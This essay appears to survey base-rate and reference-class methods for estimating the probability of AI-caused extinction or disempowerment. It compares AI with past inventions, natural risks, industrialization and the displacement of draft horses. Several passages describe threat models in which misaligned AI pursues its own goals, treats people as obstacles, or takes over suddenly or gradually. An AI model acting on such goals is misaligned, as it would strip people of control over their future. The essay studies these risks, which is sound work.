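# How likely is AI catastrophe? The probabilities implied by rival historical comparisons

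## What a base rate for AI catastrophe would measure

Many AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe, but they disagree enormously about how likely that is. They mostly have in mind either extinction or disempowerment. Extinction means the death of all humans, though in some studies the term also covers near-extinction, such as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future, for instance because AI systems run the economy and the armed forces and people cannot regain control of them. Writers often group both under "existential catastrophe", which includes extinction and any other permanent collapse or loss of humanity's potential, though the exact definition varies by study.

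Most arguments about these outcomes are based on details of AI, such as how developers train the systems, what goals the systems might pick up and whether anyone could switch them off. Another approach is to ignore those details and ask how often comparable events ended badly. People have compared AI with earlier inventions, the industrial revolution, the spread of humans among other animals and colonial conquest, and the resulting probabilities range from almost nothing to near certainty. The method is easiest to follow in a field with many past cases, so the first example is buildings.

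### A library that may run over budget

Suppose a city council budgets $100 million for a new library. The council could check the drawings, the contractor's record and the price of steel. This is the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case. The outside view forecasts from the record of similar cases, and a decent record exists for buildings. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the actual costs of 186 building projects, excluding inflation, with the estimates at the final decision to invest. On average the projects cost 58% more than planned, and about 28% overran by more than half.

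Those 186 projects are a reference class, a set of past cases with which a forecaster groups a new one. The 28% is a base rate, the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, here an overrun above half the budget. If the council knows nothing about its library except that it is a building, 28% is a sensible prior, the probability a person holds before considering evidence specific to the case. The council should then raise that figure if the design is half-finished, or lower it if the contractor has already built five near-identical libraries on budget.

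Even this simple example leaves some uncertainty. Fewer than three projects in ten overran by more than half, so a minority with very large overruns must account for the 58% average. A council that plans for the average will set aside much more than one that plans for the typical building. The data may also understate overruns, because Flyvbjerg and colleagues used only projects with good written records, and organizations that keep good records probably manage their projects better than most.

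Planners nonetheless use the method routinely. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps: choose a class of past projects broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for the cases to be comparable, work out the spread of their outcomes, and place the new project in that spread. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup did this for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter expected it to cost about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for contingencies and optimism, and Arup thought the estimate was rigorously prepared. Past rail projects still implied that the budget would have to be £400 million to have an 80% chance of being enough. Much of the method's appeal is that Arup could reach that figure without finding a mistake in the plan.

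### Why forecasters start from base rates

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view" after Kahneman had an embarrassing experience. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making in the 1970s. The members guessed they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox replied that about 40% had never finished and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he wrote down his own optimistic guess but had not connected the two. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

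Kahneman himself says the story is poor evidence and calls the close match between forecast and result a fluke. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, his 1993 paper with Dan Lovallo, argues more generally that people treat each problem as unique, base their forecasts on plans and scenarios, and neglect the statistics of the past.

Better evidence came from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner, quoted in Econlib's *Outside First* (2015), explain how the project's best forecasters would guess whether a particular family, the Renzettis, owns a pet. They would start with the share of American households that have pets, about 62%, and only then adjust for what they knew about the Renzettis. *Developing expert political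 judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training in several principles improved forecasters' accuracy scores by 6 to 11%. Forecasters also tagged their explanations with the principles they had used. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that, of these principles, only the use of comparison classes had a significant positive link to accuracy.

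That link is a correlation with tags that the forecasters chose themselves, so it is limited evidence. The questions also mostly concerned political events less than a year away. Kokotajlo concedes that the results do not directly show whether reference classes help with advanced AI. He argues, however, that the practices seem to be general skills for finding things out, and that people should use the outside view far more than they naturally do.

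There is no direct record from which to calculate a base rate for AI catastrophe, because no society has yet lived alongside machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Flyvbjerg, a strong advocate of the outside view, grants that it may miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Planners of fusion power stations have a similar problem, since they have no past fusion plants to learn from. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) describes how programmes such as Britain's STEP instead borrow cases from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and major transport projects. Their problem is milder because the borrowed cases include many overruns, whereas no class of past events includes a human extinction.

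The lack of cases also means that a probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, which starts from a prior and shifts as evidence arrives, whereas the 28% for buildings is a frequency that anyone can recount. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm, because later evidence corrects it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* that evidence on existential risks is so sparse that the prior matters far more than usual. This is the best reason to look for base rates here, but it also means that a badly chosen one can greatly distort the estimate.

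### One event, many classes

Any single event belongs to many classes with different rates, which is known as the reference class problem. For example, an Olympic stadium with a budget of $500 million is a building, a stadium, and part of an Olympics. *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) gives cost records for all three classes, again without inflation, and the last column below applies each average to the $500 million.

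| Reference class | Past cases | Average overrun | Share that overran by more than half | Implied cost of the stadium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 25% | $760 million |
| Stadiums | 51 | 32% | 16% | $660 million |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 78% | $1,295 million |

(The figure for buildings is 52% here and 58% in the newer study because the two count different sets of projects.) Stadiums are the closest physical match, but the stadium class mostly doesn't reflect a constraint on Olympic organizers, who can't open later or cut the programme to save money and so have to spend more when something goes wrong. The Olympic class does reflect it, but counts whole Games instead of single venues. The table doesn't show which resemblance matters more. Deciding that requires a view about what causes overruns, which is part of the inside view that the method was meant to keep out.

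There is no general rule for choosing a reference class. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects people who treat probability as degree of belief as well as those who define it as a frequency. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, as a car insurer does, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The arrival of superhuman AI is an individual case.

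It still resembles several things that have happened before:

- AI is a technology, and no technology has yet wiped out humanity, so this class gives a rate of extinction near zero.
- AI may remake the economy as industrialization did, and humanity as a whole came through industrialization, though many people lost their livelihoods on the way.
- An AI more capable than people would be something like a new species more capable than its neighbours, and a large share of the world's big animals died out after humans reached them.
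- People facing such an AI would be something like the societies that met European colonizers. Many of those peoples survived, but few kept control of their own affairs, which puts the rate of disempowerment close to certainty.

The fullest collection of such rates is in Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. It also covers defects in consumer products, accidents with existing AI systems, and the power of governments and corporations over individuals. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, however, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no reference class fits.

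### Outcome, unit and window

Choosing a reference class does not by itself produce a probability, and even forecasters who agree on a whole model may reach very different answers. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that research on influenza viruses would set off a global pandemic. Both multiplied the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a wider escape, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million. For AI, a forecaster has to settle at least three things before counting anything.

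The base rate depends partly on which outcome is counted. Gorillas are not extinct, but they would count as disempowered because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has observed, their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction and then, in place of disempowerment, the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that AI would come to control. That share is easier to measure because there are records of land and wealth. But it matches what people fear less closely, since an AI that controlled most resources could in theory leave humanity better off. It is also not a probability, and a certain loss of 30% of the world's resources is very different from a 30% chance of losing all of them, although both can appear in a table as "30%".

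The unit of counting matters just as much, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten islands have a hundred native bird species, each living on only one island. One large island has 55 species, and nine small islands have five each. Over 500 years, rats reach every island once. They wipe out 50 species on the large island and none on the small ones. One of the ten landings led to extinctions, a rate of 10%, while 50 of the hundred species died out, a rate of 50%. Both rates are correct. The second is higher because the one disaster happened where most of the species lived, and counting by species gives that island more than half the weight. A forecaster has to decide whether to treat AI as another landing or humanity as another species, and the data can't settle that choice.

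Freitas-Groff makes a real version of this switch. About half of the large-animal species died out after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff reasons that the other primates caused no known extinctions, averages that share over all 450 primate species, and gets about 0.1%.

A base rate can also be measured per year, and the chance of disaster then depends on how many years are counted. The islands had one disaster in 500 years, or 0.2% a year. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 2% over ten years and 9.5% over fifty. Unlike the rate per landing, these figures include the chance that no rats arrive in the period. Similarly, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 depends both on whether anyone builds superhuman AI by then and on the chance of catastrophe if they do. A base rate per invention can therefore differ a good deal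 from a forecast for a given date, even if people agree on how dangerous AI is.

Freitas-Groff reports rates over ten years, over fifty years and over the whole course of an event. The rates should rise in that order, but in some cases they do not, because it is hard to say what counts as one event. Humans took thousands of years to spread across the continents, and a superhuman AI would presumably act much faster, so Freitas-Groff uses estimates of computing power to convert ten or fifty years of AI activity into an equivalent stretch of human history. Without such a conversion, the first decade of AI would look almost harmless, because the first human settlers of a continent killed off very little in ten years.

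## Past technologies and other alleged extinction threats

If AI belongs with past technologies, the observed rate of extinction is zero, because no invention has wiped out humanity. But the probability that the next invention will do so can't be zero. A new drug that has harmed none of its first nine patients may still harm the tenth, and doctors would be more confident in it if it had harmed none of its first 81. Statisticians have several standard ways to estimate a probability from a record like this.

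### Estimating a rate from no events

The oldest method comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He assumed that, before any trials, every disaster rate between 0 and 100% is equally likely. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* survivals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run of survivals is strong evidence against high rates but weak evidence against low ones. Averaging the possible rates, each weighted by that chance, gives a probability of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trial ends in disaster.

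Many statisticians prefer the Jeffreys prior, a starting assumption written Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. After *n* trials without a disaster, it gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) that the next trial will end in one. In effect, Laplace's rule adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary survival to the real record, while the Jeffreys prior adds half of each.

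Another calculation uses no prior. At a rate of 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*), *n* survivals in a row would have had only a 1% chance.

| Method | After 9 survivals | After 81 survivals |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Rate that would make the record a 1% fluke | 40% | 5.5% |

The last row gives an upper bound on the extinction rate. Nine survivals are too few to confidently rule out a rate as high as 40% per dangerous invention, but this doesn't mean that the tenth has a 40% chance of killing everyone.

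The first two rows depend heavily on the prior, and few people would have started with one so pessimistic. With *n* = 0, both formulas give a 50% chance of extinction. Someone who had adopted the Jeffreys prior before the first dangerous invention would have given humanity about a 19% chance of surviving nine such inventions and a 6% chance of surviving 81. Suppose a forecaster instead starts at 1%, by adding half an imaginary disaster and 49.5 imaginary survivals. The estimate is then 0.8% instead of 5% after nine survivals, and 0.4% instead of 0.6% after 81, so the prior matters much less with the longer record.

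### Which inventions count

The value of *n* is a matter of judgment too, because most inventions never threatened anyone. Nobody learns much about AI from the harmlessness of the zip fastener. Freitas-Groff therefore tries to count only the inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity, using Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He does this in three ways and applies the Jeffreys prior to each, looking at the fifty years after an invention:

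- Counting the broad categories of threatening invention gives nine cases and an estimate of 5%.
- Counting each threatening invention separately gives 81 cases and an estimate of 0.6%.
- Taking the share of today's emerging technologies that plausibly threaten extinction, and assuming that the same share of past technologies would have looked threatening, gives about seven cases and an estimate of 6.3%.

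Most of the gap between 0.6% and 5% comes from counting individual inventions in one estimate and categories of inventions in the other. If 81 inventions fall into nine categories, the average category contains nine inventions, and nine separate risks of 0.6% add up to about 5%. So the two estimates imply roughly the same level of danger from past technology, and differ mainly in whether they treat AI as one invention or a category of them. Developers have already released far more than nine AI systems, but it would be odd to count each one as a separate extinction threat.

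A larger problem is that the estimate depends on which inventions count as "threatening". Freitas-Groff includes an invention if he can construct a story in which it leads to something like extinction, and he acknowledges that this is subjective. A stricter judge who counted only nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens would have two cases and an estimate of 17%. A more lenient judge who counted a thousand inventions would get 0.05%. The stricter standard gives a higher estimate because it leaves fewer survivals to count as evidence against extinction.

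Freitas-Groff expects these estimates to be too high because they start from a prior of 50% and leave out everything else people know, including that humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. That seems right, at least for the 5% and 6.3% figures, which depend more on the prior than on the history of technology.

### Asteroids, supernovae and biological attacks

AI is also one of the things that people have said could cause human extinction. Researchers have estimated the probability that some of the others would do so from physical or historical evidence, and Freitas-Groff uses these estimates as another starting point. One reason for the comparison is that the case for fearing AI, like the case for fearing the others, is mostly an argument about something that hasn't happened. Another is that extinction requires nearly everyone to die at around the same time, and whatever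 makes that hard for an asteroid or a virus to cause could also make it hard for an AI.

The highest of the resulting figures is 0.056% over fifty years, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for technologies.

For natural threats, the usual method is to work out how often a sufficiently large event occurs. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collect such frequencies from geology and astronomy. An asteroid at least 5 km across hits the Earth about once in 6 million years, and a supernova explodes dangerously close about once in 100 million. Even if every one of these events killed everybody, the risk over fifty years would be about 0.0008% for asteroids and 0.00005% for supernovae. (Freitas-Groff has considerably higher yearly rates for both, which look too high, but they don't affect the 0.056% maximum.)

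Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also set an upper limit on all natural risks combined, including any that nobody has thought of. With a constant yearly extinction rate *μ*, the chance that a species lasts *t* years is e^(−*μt*). Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the rate were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. They think it is probably below 1 in 87,000, or 0.06% over fifty years. The reasoning is the same as for inventions, but 200,000 years is a much better record than nine or 81 survivals. The limit covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined, so it doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or AI.

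The 0.056% figure comes from bioterrorism, where the evidence is much weaker. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, start from earlier research showing that death tolls from terrorist attacks with biological and chemical weapons roughly follow a power law. An attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that held at every scale, the share of attacks that kill more than *N* people would be 1/√*N*, or about 1 in 70,000 for five billion deaths. They assume one attack a year and guess that a tenth of attacks on that scale would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 0.00014%.

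Freitas-Groff drops the guessed factor of one tenth and raises *N* to eight billion, roughly the world's population. That gives 0.00112% a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. Keeping the factor would make these figures a tenth as large.

This is an enormous extrapolation. In the main list of bioterrorist incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, the only deaths are the five caused by the American anthrax letters of 2001. We have no particular reason to expect a pattern among small attacks to continue up to the death of every human, including people in remote places and people with rare genetic resistance. On the other hand, biotechnology may make weapons easier to build, and the historical data can't reflect that. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

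The class also looks safer than it might because Freitas-Groff leaves out estimates that rest on personal judgment. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. That is about 1.7% over fifty years, thirty times the maximum in Freitas-Groff's list. Leaving out such guesses is reasonable in a search for base rates, but it means the threats with the best data, which are mostly natural and very rare, dominate the class. Hardly any data exist for the newer threats that most resemble AI.

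### Catastrophes that killed part of humanity

Disasters short of extinction have happened, so their historical rate can be estimated. Jacob Steinhardt, in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, combines Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divides each death toll by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade, so such events have occurred at a rate of about 2% a year. All were wars, famines or epidemics.

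Among events this large, those that kill ten times the share of humanity are about ten times as rare. Steinhardt uses this pattern to estimate that events killing at least 10% of humanity occur at a rate of about 0.2% a year. If these rates stayed constant, the next fifty years would have a 64% chance of at least one event that kills 1% or more of humanity, and a 9.5% chance of at least one that kills 10% or more.

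The rate of major disasters may not stay constant. Steinhardt counts nine major famines and five major wars in the first half of the twentieth century, but only one of each in the second half. Better food production probably explains part of the decline and may last, but the long peace between great powers may not. Older records are also patchy, so the count for earlier centuries is probably too low.

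For most of the past, the pattern can't have extended to events that kill all of humanity. Extended that far, it implies an extinction risk of 0.02% a year, or 1% over fifty years, and at that rate one would expect forty extinctions in the 200,000 years that humans have existed. Either the pattern is recent or it breaks down somewhere between a terrible catastrophe and extinction. The second possibility is one more reason to distrust the bioterrorism figure.

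Steinhardt concludes, in the sceptics' favour, that being a new technology can't by itself raise the risk far above the historical rate, because people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on this scale. Weapons killed many people in the wars on the list, but the technological disasters that Steinhardt considered killed far fewer people than the worst wars, famines and epidemics.

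Steinhardt is still worried about AI because it shares features with the real causes of past catastrophes. It can copy itself and adapt quickly, as a new pathogen does, and AI systems could learn to coordinate in very large groups, as armies do. The historical rate implies a 5% chance over 25 years of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity. Steinhardt adds another 10 percentage points for AI, based on a personal view of what AI is like.

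### Objections to reasoning from survival

Every estimate that relies on humanity's survival faces the objection that nobody could have observed anything else. Historians would count zero human extinctions whether the world was safe or was very dangerous and humanity had survived by luck. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on observed frequencies therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would leave no observers.

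They give the example of a supervolcano that has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, where each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. In any period, there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors would therefore find eruptions in only one period out of 11 and underestimate the rate by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. A world with such a volcano has only a 55% chance of surviving each period, and about one chance in 160,000 of surviving twenty. Surviving twenty periods is therefore strong evidence that the volcano is less dangerous than that. The survivors have one reason to think that the observed frequency of eruptions is too low and another to think that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two cancel out, so the observed frequency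 is a good guide if the record is long enough.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who learns all about the Earth's history. She could have found that humanity had died out, so her evidence has no selection problem, and after a long run without fatal eruptions she should conclude that they are rare. A human with the same geological data knows almost exactly what she knows. The only difference is that he is the human and she is the Martian, which doesn't affect how likely fatal eruptions are, so he should also conclude that they are rare. The argument assumes that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the outcome affects how many people will ever exist, an assumption Thomas expects to be somewhat controversial.

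Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the worry more seriously but find that it makes little difference. If extinction were very likely each year, the species that survived to develop science would mostly have done so early and would have a short past, whereas ours is long. In their simplest model, the bias raises the upper bound on natural risk by less than a factor of two. They find that it becomes severe only if intelligent observers almost never appear early, which they consider implausible. Even if the objection were correct, it would only remove the evidence from survival and leave forecasters with their prior, without showing that technology is dangerous.

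A different objection is that most inventions do nothing until somebody uses them, whereas an advanced AI might pursue its own goals and treat people as obstacles. Freitas-Groff regards this as the best explanation of why man-made risks could be much higher than natural ones, since killing every human by accident is difficult. One reply is that people have always used dangerous technologies to pursue their own goals. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe how the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons with the express aim of causing extinction. The cult lacked the ability to carry out its plan, so its failure shows that intent alone isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about an agent more capable than everyone who opposes it.

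A forecaster could restrict the class to inventions that pursue their own goals, but that would leave no completed cases, and with *n* = 0 the Jeffreys formula returns its starting value of 50%. The objection is a good reason to look at other classes, in which the newcomers were agents, but it doesn't give a better estimate for this one.

The most dangerous inventions are also recent, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out, so their clean records are short. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If each year counts as a trial, the formula gives a ceiling of 5.5% on the yearly extinction risk, which is far too high to be reassuring. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. If one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four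 times their near-certain ceiling on natural risk.

Freitas-Groff's method allows for this only slightly. His ten-year estimates, which run from 0.5% to 5.9%, imply 91 inventions instead of 81, presumably because about ten are old enough for the shorter window but not the longer one. A better reply is to find something similar with a longer history. When critics feared that a particle collider might create a black hole or otherwise destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies without causing such a disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that estimates of the risk from one such collider ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million. AI has no natural counterpart that close, so forecasters can't extend its record this way.

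## Industrialization

Unlike most inventions, advanced AI might change how people produce almost everything. The nearest precedent is industrialization, in which machines took over much of the work that people and animals had done by muscle. Industrialization left humanity far larger and richer. Around 1800 the world had about a billion people, with a life expectancy at birth of roughly 30 years. It now has more than eight billion, and life expectancy is above 70.

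This class therefore implies almost no risk of extinction. The Jeffreys formula would still give 25% after one industrial revolution, but that number comes almost entirely from the prior. The class's implications for disempowerment are less clear, because different groups fared so differently.

### Stagnant wages and obsolete trades

British workers waited a long time for their share of the gains from industrialization. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares output per worker with the real wage (the wage adjusted for the cost of living).

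| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in the real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

The pause in the title is the first period, which Friedrich Engels described in his 1845 book on the English working class. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the mid-nineteenth, and recovered by 1900. Some historians think workers did better. Gregory Clark, the most recent of them when Allen wrote, argues that wages grew faster and output more slowly than the usual figures show, but Allen finds Clark's figures unconvincing.

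Allen's explanation of the recovery matters more for AI than the length of the pause. New machines made capital more profitable, and the owners saved and invested their profits. After several decades they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, and wages then rose with productivity. But in Allen's model, production still requires workers. If AI systems could do that work too, more investment might never raise wages.

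The averages also hide people whose skills lost nearly all their value. Britain's handloom weavers had at first done well out of mechanization, because spinning machines turned out more yarn than they could weave. Then came the power loom. There were roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the early 1860s, and pay in the trade had collapsed long before the end. Most of them, or their children, eventually found other work, so the occupation disappeared but the people survived. (Societies that industrial powers conquered often fared much worse, but they are better compared with other conquered peoples.)

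### The working horse

Horses had no other work to move to. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the American farm census, gives the number of both animals on farms.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 million |
| 1880 | 12.2 million |
| 1920 | 25.2 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1959 | 3.0 million |

The number of horses and mules on American farms fell 88% in under forty years after 1920. Over much the same period, the number of tractors on those farms rose from about 246,000 to nearly 4.7 million, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, cites research in the South in which replacing mules with tractors cut the operating cost of some tasks by up to half. Between 1948 and 1958, slaughterhouses turned about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms into animal food,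 mostly for dogs and cats.

The earlier rows show that the number of horses and mules rose nearly sixfold between 1840 and 1920, while Americans were building railways and factories. Some of that growth came from the spread of farming into the West, but it does show that demand for horses could grow through decades of industrialization. A forecaster in 1920 who looked only at the horses' record would have had little reason to expect the collapse. The human record has the same weakness, since nearly all of it comes from machines that needed people to run them.

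Still, horses didn't go extinct, and they never had any control over their future to lose. Their history is better evidence about what happens to a population that is no longer useful to those in charge than about how likely humans are to end up in that position.

### Horses or factory owners

People who use industrialization as a guide to AI have to decide which group corresponds to humanity. If humans correspond to the horses, the comparison suggests that the human population would collapse within a few decades of a cheaper substitute arriving. If they correspond to the factory owners, it suggests that they would profit greatly. Capital's share of British national income rose from about 20% to over 40% during industrialization, and Allen estimates that the annual return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

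Humans resemble the horses because AI may do their work better and more cheaply, but they also resemble the owners because people own the AI, at least for now. Unlike horses, people can also vote, retrain, and buy shares in the companies whose machines replace them. The weavers fall between the horses and the owners because they owned little and lost their trade, but other employers still had a use for them.

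Industrialization gives no single figure for disempowerment because a forecaster cannot tell from the historical record which of these counterparts to choose. The choice depends on whether people will keep control of AI systems and the wealth they produce, which is most of what the base rate was supposed to help estimate.

### Would people keep their influence without their jobs?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to worry that humans will end up closer to the horses. Economies have served human interests partly because they needed human workers and consumers, and states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even under a bad government, people have some power if they can strike or refuse orders as soldiers. If machines become better than people at almost everything, competition will push companies and states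 to replace them, and people will lose this source of influence. This can happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Losses in one area may also speed up losses in others, for example if a state that no longer depends on its citizens' taxes stops protecting their wealth.

As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an AI catastrophe could leave people numerous and prosperous but permanently disempowered. Engels' pause wouldn't count as permanent disempowerment, because British workers later gained higher wages and the vote.

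Tom Davidson makes the best case against this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People who stop earning wages can still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and if the systems earn something, governments can tax it. Davidson accepts that this could concentrate wealth and power in very few hands. But the heads of the leading states and AI companies would have excellent AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a response. Davidson therefore thinks all humans would probably lose power only if the AI systems were misaligned, meaning they pursued goals their developers didn't intend. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power without misalignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

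That is a good answer to the claim that losing wages means losing everything, but it is less reassuring about property, which is only worth something while a state enforces the owner's rights. An investor who loses her property can't go back to work if her labour is worthless. Formal authority can also remain after real power is gone. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has no say in the rates. But Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, so the English kings' loss of power looks more like the sudden AI takeover that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own scenario of quiet drift.

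Much of the disagreement is about whose loss of power counts. Most people own little capital, so they could lose nearly all their influence in Davidson's scenario as well. A forecaster who counts that as disempowerment should give a much higher probability than one who requires every human to lose control, even if both expect the same events.

### Two attempts at a number

Freitas-Groff gives two sets of figures related to industrialization, though he doesn't use it to estimate the probability of disempowerment. The first is the rate at which major inventions transformed the world on the scale of the industrial revolution or writing. If *k* of *n* inventions were transformative, the Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). Over fifty years this comes to 17.8% if only potentially transformative inventions count, grouped into categories, and to 1.3% if all historic inventions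 do. The two estimates differ mostly because of the size of *n*. They depend less on the prior than the estimates for extinction do, because some inventions have transformed the world.

Neither number is a probability of harm, since the industrial revolution itself counts as a transformation. To estimate the risk of disempowerment, a forecaster would have to multiply the 17.8% by the chance that a transformation leaves people without control, which Freitas-Groff's count doesn't measure. The 17.8% may also be too low for a superhuman AI, which would be far more likely to transform the world than the average promising invention.

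For the second set of figures, Freitas-Groff treats governments and corporations as a kind of superhuman agent, because they combine the minds of many people, and looks at what share of the world they control. Governments own about 9.4% of global assets, corporations own more than half, and 99.9% of people are citizens of some state. He puts only half the weight on his conversion from computing power to human history, under which AI would have the full share within fifty years. AI would have almost nothing without the conversion, so he halves the shares, which gives a range of 4.7% to 50%.

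These figures are again shares, not probabilities, and Freitas-Groff warns that it is hard to separate what belongs to an organization from what belongs to its members, as when shareholders own a corporation's assets. The top of the range is especially doubtful because it counts citizens as under a state's control, although citizens in a democracy also have some control over the state. He puts self-employment at virtually 100% before the industrial revolution and about 10% in the United States today. He considered using this decline too, but left it out of his extinction estimates because it mostly shows that organizations absorbed people.

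### Hanson's four jumps in growth

The economist Robin Hanson treats industrialization as one of the rare jumps in the speed of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fits a model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years and adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier case. In each era, output (or brain size) doubles at a steady rate until a much faster mode of growth takes over.

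| Source of growth | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

In the model, the change from farming to industry is slow and still incomplete, which is why the date for industry is so late and why the actual economy takes longer than 6.3 years to double. If the next jump is as large as one of the earlier three, the new doubling time will be 6.3 years divided by 150, 250 or 140, or between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

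Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate", but a small change to the model makes it much less precise. When he adds a phase of growth beginning in 1730, the average error is 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and the predicted next doubling time ranges from about 2.6 weeks to four years. The timing of the next jump is even less certain. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings of output as the hunting or farming era, the jump would have come in 1976 or 1996 under the model he prefers.

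Economic history may not consist of jumps. Research for Open Philanthropy instead describes growth that has tended to speed up as the economy has got larger. Another modeller, commenting on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, thinks the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. Hanson agrees in *Testing My Growth Model* that the early data are poor. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, he accepts that nobody can be very sure of such patterns but thinks it would be crazy to ignore them.

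Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objects in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that the cases differ too much from one another, and from AI, to support a forecast. A student's past essays are good evidence of when the next one will be finished because much the same causes are at work each time, but brains, farms and factories have no such common cause. Yudkowsky could just as easily group self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that it will change far more than Hanson expects. Hanson replies that he has never relied on this projection alone.

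The four jumps show that growth has sometimes sped up enormously, so a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a very fast AI transition as unprecedented. But they can't establish a probability of disempowerment on their own, partly because Hanson measures output and not who benefited from it. If a forecaster counts two jumps in which newcomers displaced whoever had been dominant, the arrival of humans and the arrival of farming, the Jeffreys formula gives (2 + 0.5)/(4 + 1), or 50%. Including industry because machines replaced horses would raise the estimate to 70%, and leaving out farming because many hunters became farmers themselves would lower it to 30%.

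## Species displaced by more capable species

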